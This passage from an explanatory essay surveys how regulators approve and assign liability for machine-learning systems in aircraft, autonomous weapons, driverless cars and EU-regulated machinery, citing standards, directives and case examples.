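ASTM F3269, a standard from ASTM International, extends that idea. It describes a run-time guard built like the Simplex architecture, with one or more backup functions. The first version, from 2017, covered drones, and the 2021 version covers aircraft systems in general. Developers must build the guard and the backup to the assurance level required for the danger involved, but can provide less evidence for the complex function.

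Pairing a learned controller with a simple guard could eventually allow learned controllers in larger aircraft. Under ARP4754B, the general standard for developing aircraft systems, two independent parts can share the protection against a catastrophic failure, one at level A and the other at level C. The guard could take level A and the learned controller level C, which the first edition of ED-324 covers. But an authority would have to accept that the parts are independent, and they would not be if both relied on the same camera. The approach also works poorly when the learned part is the only source of information. A guard can stop an aircraft from descending too low, but it cannot check a network's estimate of the runway's position unless it has another way to find the runway.

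### Military aircraft and weapons

The armed forces approve their own aircraft, which do not need a civil certificate. This allowed the X-62A to fly under the control of learned agents, with its safety limits in place and a pilot on board. Weapons need further scrutiny because they are intended to cause harm, and that harm must fall on lawful targets. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to examine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The United States is not a party to the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

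Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, sets extra conditions for autonomous weapons. Their design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve every shot. Testers must check that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must also keep to the time and area its operators intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. Senior officials review most such weapons before development and again before use, but some are exempt, such as certain defences against incoming attacks.

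The directive also requires a system to be tested again if its way of operating changes, for example through machine learning, to show that it has kept its safety features and still works as intended. For a model that engineers retrain between missions, this is much like the civil rule. A weapon that learned during a mission could hardly comply, but the directive does not ban such weapons outright.

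In May 2021 the ICRC called on governments to prohibit by law autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit the others by type of target, duration, area and scale of use.

Under the first ban, a weapon's effects must be predictable, but its exact movements need not be. A learned weapon that might approach a warship from either side could be allowed if it operated briefly in an area with no other ships. A landmine could be banned despite its predictable mechanism, because nobody knows whom it will injure. The proposal therefore does not ban neural networks as such.

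Critics object that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons, so a new treaty would add little. The United States has made a similar argument, adding that autonomy could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more precise. Governments could also disagree about how much predictability the word "sufficiently" requires. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, since a software update could turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one without any visible change.

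The objection about vagueness is reasonable, but aviation authorities handle similar terms by setting levels and asking for evidence. Weapons are harder because the usual statistics fail. A test result applies to later use only if the conditions are similar, and an enemy has every reason to change them. For example, an enemy can deliberately cause a distribution shift by using a camouflage pattern that no tester thought of. This is a strong argument for the ICRC's limits on area, duration and targets, which reduce the possible harm without requiring an accurate forecast.

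Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2023 their expert group agreed that states should, where necessary, limit the targets of such weapons and the duration, area and scale of their operation. That October, the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a binding treaty by 2026. In November 2025, 156 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution to move towards negotiations, and five voted against, including the United States and Russia. The expert group's mandate ran until the Convention's review conference, scheduled for November 2026, where any single member could block a decision to negotiate a treaty because decisions need consensus. At the end of 2026, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force.

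## Approving driverless cars and other learning machines

While aviation authorities judge software mainly by how a company developed it, road authorities have traditionally tested an example of the finished car. A brake test specifies a speed, a road surface and a maximum stopping distance, and any two laboratories should get nearly the same result. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, extended this approach to systems that drive a car within its lane on a motorway. It includes a formula for vehicles that cut in. If the car is closing on such a vehicle at v metres per second, it must avoid a crash whenever the time left before impact is more than

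v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term allows for braking at 6 metres per second squared, and the second for a short delay. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds, or 12 metres.

Engineers can repeat such a test after every software update, and nobody has to trust the company's judgement. But a pass is evidence about only one manoeuvre. The evidence may be even weaker for a learned policy, because a company can train the policy on the published test until it passes, even if it gets no better at other cut-ins. Regulators also cannot write tests for scenes that nobody has thought of.

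Newer rules therefore rely more on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The authority reviews the argument and audits the company's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, approving releases and dealing with incidents. Once the cars are in service, the company must report how they perform.

### A fragment of a safety case

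A safety case breaks a broad claim, such as "this car is safe enough for these streets", into smaller claims that evidence can support. One small piece might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A car that comes to a closed freeway lane enters it less than once in 10,000 times. |
| Argument | The car enters only if its map lacks the closure and its perception system also misses the cones. |
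| Evidence | In a survey of 10,000 closures, the map lacked 500 and the perception system missed 10. |
| Doubt | The closures that the map lacks may also be the ones that are hardest to see. |

If the two kinds of error are independent, the car enters 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of closures, or one in 20,000, and the claim holds. But a crew that closes a lane at short notice may both put out fewer cones and fail to tell the map's owner. If all ten closures that the perception system missed were among the 500, the rate is one in 1,000 and the claim is false. Even if none of them were, the 3/n rule shows only that the rate is below about one in 3,300. Without assuming independence, the company would need 30,000 closures with no double failure to support its claim.

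The obvious objection to safety cases is that companies write their own. In 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the dangers behind the fire, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe. Outside reviewers can look for such assumptions, but they need enough expertise and access to the company's data, so a safety case demands much more of the authority than a fixed test does.

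### What three standards add for learned parts

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a neural network can misread a lane closure even when nothing has broken and the code is correct. ISO 21448 (2022) covers this kind of hazard, which it calls "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers look for conditions that trigger hazards, such as low sun behind a row of cones, and reduce the risk in the hazardous scenarios they know. They also search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a learned component, this means looking in advance for distribution shift, where conditions differ from those in the training data.

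ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the model itself. Under it, developers should turn the car's safety requirements into requirements for the model and its data, manage datasets as carefully as software, analyse the model's errors and keep monitoring it in use. It is the nearest road equivalent to aviation's learning assurance. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard.

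UL 4600, first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, covers the whole safety case. It lists topics that the case must address, including gaps in the training data, unfamiliar objects and the effects of retraining. It also requires an independent assessment and a set of safety performance indicators, measurements that would reveal a false claim. For the lane-closure claim, an indicator might be the number of times cars enter a closed lane per 10,000 closures, and a few early entries would lead the engineers to re-examine the argument. UL 4600 sets no pass mark for driving, so somebody else must decide how safe a car must be.

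### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations body for vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, including Japan, Britain and the members of the EU. The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which also suits countries with other systems, such as the United States.

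Both texts depend mainly on the safety case. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, told a meeting in March that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Companies must still test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), and simulators must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). The rules also require reports on performance in service and a system that stores driving data, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026).

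The January 2026 draft required a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is measured against all drivers, so it does not directly show whether the cars meet this standard. A careful driver would also be unlikely to go round a stopped school bus, so a good crash record alone is not enough to meet it.

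Neither text was binding in December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft UN Regulation to member countries on 30 July. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. The Global Technical Regulation takes effect in a country only when that country makes it part of its own law, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

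The older UN Regulation No. 156 governs software changes in countries that approve vehicles before sale. The maker needs an audited system for managing updates and must assess whether each update affects anything the authority approved. If it does, the authority has to extend the approval before the maker installs the update.

### Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU has had its own rules for driverless vehicles since 2022, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. A national authority examines the maker's safety case, audits its safety management and carries out or witnesses tests, and the maker must report on performance afterwards. As adopted, the regulation allowed only small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of one type a year. It gives one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible safety target. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need 30 million hours without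 a death to show that it meets this target, which would take a thousand cars about three and a half years of driving day and night. The maker therefore has to rely on argument as well as test driving. An update that affects the approved system needs an extension of the approval, as under the UN rules.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a test for self-driving cars: they must drive legally and at least as safely as "careful and competent human drivers". A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives, and it commits a crime if it hides or falsifies safety information. A person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. The company must ensure that the car still passes the test whatever software it installs, and the government can change, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The Act leaves the details on updates to later regulations.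 The government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, no federal official approves a new car before sale. The maker certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how well software drives. NHTSA acts mostly after cars are on the road. Companies must report certain crashes to the agency and recall vehicles with a safety defect, even when the remedy is an over-the-air update. They may install new driving software without asking NHTSA first. In the school-bus recall, every affected Waymo car had the fix before the company filed its report with NHTSA.

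US states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits for testing and for commercial service, so it was able to take Waymo's driverless cars off the freeways without proving a defect. Companies also need approval from California's regulator to expand their operational design domain. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Texas required very little until 2025, when it passed a law requiring state authorisation.

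Approval before release might not have caught the school-bus fault. Under the European rules, Waymo would first have had to recognise that a new way of predicting other road users' movements affected the approved system, and its engineers did not foresee how the change would affect the cars' behaviour at a school bus. The American rules also allow faster repairs, since a company does not have to wait for an authority to extend an approval, but the public may be the first to encounter a fault. Reports from the road matter under both sets of rules because they can reveal problems that nobody predicted.

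### Robots covered by the Machinery Regulation

The EU has separate laws for road vehicles and aircraft, but warehouse robots, factory arms and hospital delivery robots come under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It applies from 20 January 2027. Makers can assess most machines themselves, but for the six categories in Part A of Annex I they must use a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has authorised to assess products.

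Item 5 on that list is any safety component "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". Item 6 covers machines with such a system built in. For these machines, the notified body assesses only the built-in system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). The maker can have a sample examined, its whole quality system approved or every unit checked, as Gorenflos Lopez sets out.

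A safety function protects people from a risk. A network that stops a robot arm when a hand comes near performs a safety function, but a network that decides how to grip a box normally does not. If a conventional guard keeps people safe, a maker can therefore use a learned gripping policy without a notified body's assessment under these items. Run-time assurance in aircraft follows the same logic.

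Annex III of the Regulation also prohibits a control system with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy from causing the machine to "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". The machine may still take any path inside that space, so the rule does not make each movement predictable.

A robot's movement space is fairly easy to enforce, for example with a virtual fence, but its task is harder to define. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, notes that the user, not the maker, often decides what a robot does and where, and that both change from day to day. A software update or a new gripper may require wider limits. Mahler expects technical standards to deal with this. If the maker defines the task as "move objects", the definition excludes almost nothing, but the customer may have to change a definition like "move these boxes to that shelf" every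 week.

Other provisions in Annex III deal with learning more directly. The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even during a learning phase, where this could create a danger. People must be able to correct it at all times. It must also be able to record data about safety-related decisions, which the maker keeps for a year. Where relevant, it must tell its operators what it is going to do and why. This is close to a legal requirement for process predictability, but the machine does not have to inform passers-by.

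If somebody changes the software in a way the maker did not foresee, and the change creates a danger that calls for new guards or similar protection, the law treats it as a substantial modification. Whoever made the change then takes on the maker's duties. When the maker changes a model that a notified body has examined, it must inform that body, which has to approve any change that could affect compliance.

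### Whether a frozen model is self-evolving

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether items 5 and 6 cover a network that learned in the laboratory to detect hands and has not changed since.

Intertek (2025), a testing company that sells such assessments, argues that the stricter rules can apply even to a system that did all its learning before it was sold. On its reading, the system only has to be able to adapt its behaviour using what it has learned. The reasons for the stricter rules partly support this. Mahler quotes a passage from the Regulation's introduction that lists opacity and dependence on data among the causes of increased risk, and a frozen network has both.

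The wording favours the narrower reading. In ordinary English, something that stays the same does not evolve, and the Regulation refers elsewhere to a machine's "learning phase" and to the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. The drafting history also supports this reading. The European Commission's 2021 proposal listed software with safety functions, "including AI systems", and the legislators replaced this with the phrase about self-evolving behaviour. DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, distinguishes systems that stop learning, and then always behave the same way, from those that continue to learn in use. The narrower reading seems legally better, although it leaves out many of the networks that are hardest to check.

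According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, four industry associations complained that the meaning was unsettled and asked for the AI provisions to start at least 24 months after official guidance. They dropped this request in an updated paper in March 2026. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) replied that the list was already clear, but the two readings differ too much for that to be convincing. The Commission published the first chapters of its guide in October 2026. In November its drafting group had still not agreed on the chapter about AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. The guide will not be binding, so a court may have to settle the meaning.

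For some products the dispute will make little difference at first. Part B of the same annex lists devices that detect people, whether or not they use machine learning. Makers may assess Part B products themselves only if they fully apply official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need outside assessment by a notified body, as the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm. Until such standards exist for learned detectors, a hand detector that no longer learns would need outside assessment on either reading.

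In July 2026 the European Union removed most machinery from the direct scope of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. An AI safety component counts as high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment. The meaning of "self-evolving" may therefore also determine which makers have to meet the new requirements.

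### Who answers for the harm

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and can control it. Neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns in use can predict, even in principle, what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they cause.

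One reply is that people still choose to build the machine, release it and keep it in service. Sven Nyholm (2018) argues that robots such as self-driving cars act under human supervision, so responsibility belongs to the people who supervise and can update them. Another reply is that a company can be responsible without foreseeing each error. It may not know which road closure its car will misread, yet know that its cars misread about one in 1,000. If it releases them anyway, it has knowingly accepted that risk. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into several gaps, including gaps over who deserves blame, who owes an explanation and who must prevent the next accident. A company can owe an explanation and a repair even if no individual deserves blame.

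Matthias's argument, like Scherer's about learning weapons, is weaker for a frozen model, which the maker can test before release.

The law can also compensate victims without blaming anyone. In Britain, a 2018 Act makes the insurer pay people injured by a car that was driving itself. The insurer can then claim the money from whoever was liable, such as the maker. In the EU, makers have been liable for defective products without proof of fault since the 1980s. A new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

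Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the product goes on sale. The Directive's introduction adds that a maker who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm it causes. A company therefore cannot escape liability simply by showing that its robot learned the dangerous behaviour after leaving the factory.

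A maker can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. The Directive removes this defence when the defect comes from software or an update under the maker's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Opaque models make it hard for an injured person to prove what went wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the person shows that this is likely. The maker can still try to prove otherwise.

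In many countries, the maker can still argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence would probably be weak for a car that misread an unusual scene, because engineers have known for decades that neural networks can fail on unfamiliar inputs. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale. If an update or continued learning changes the product substantially, the ten years start again.
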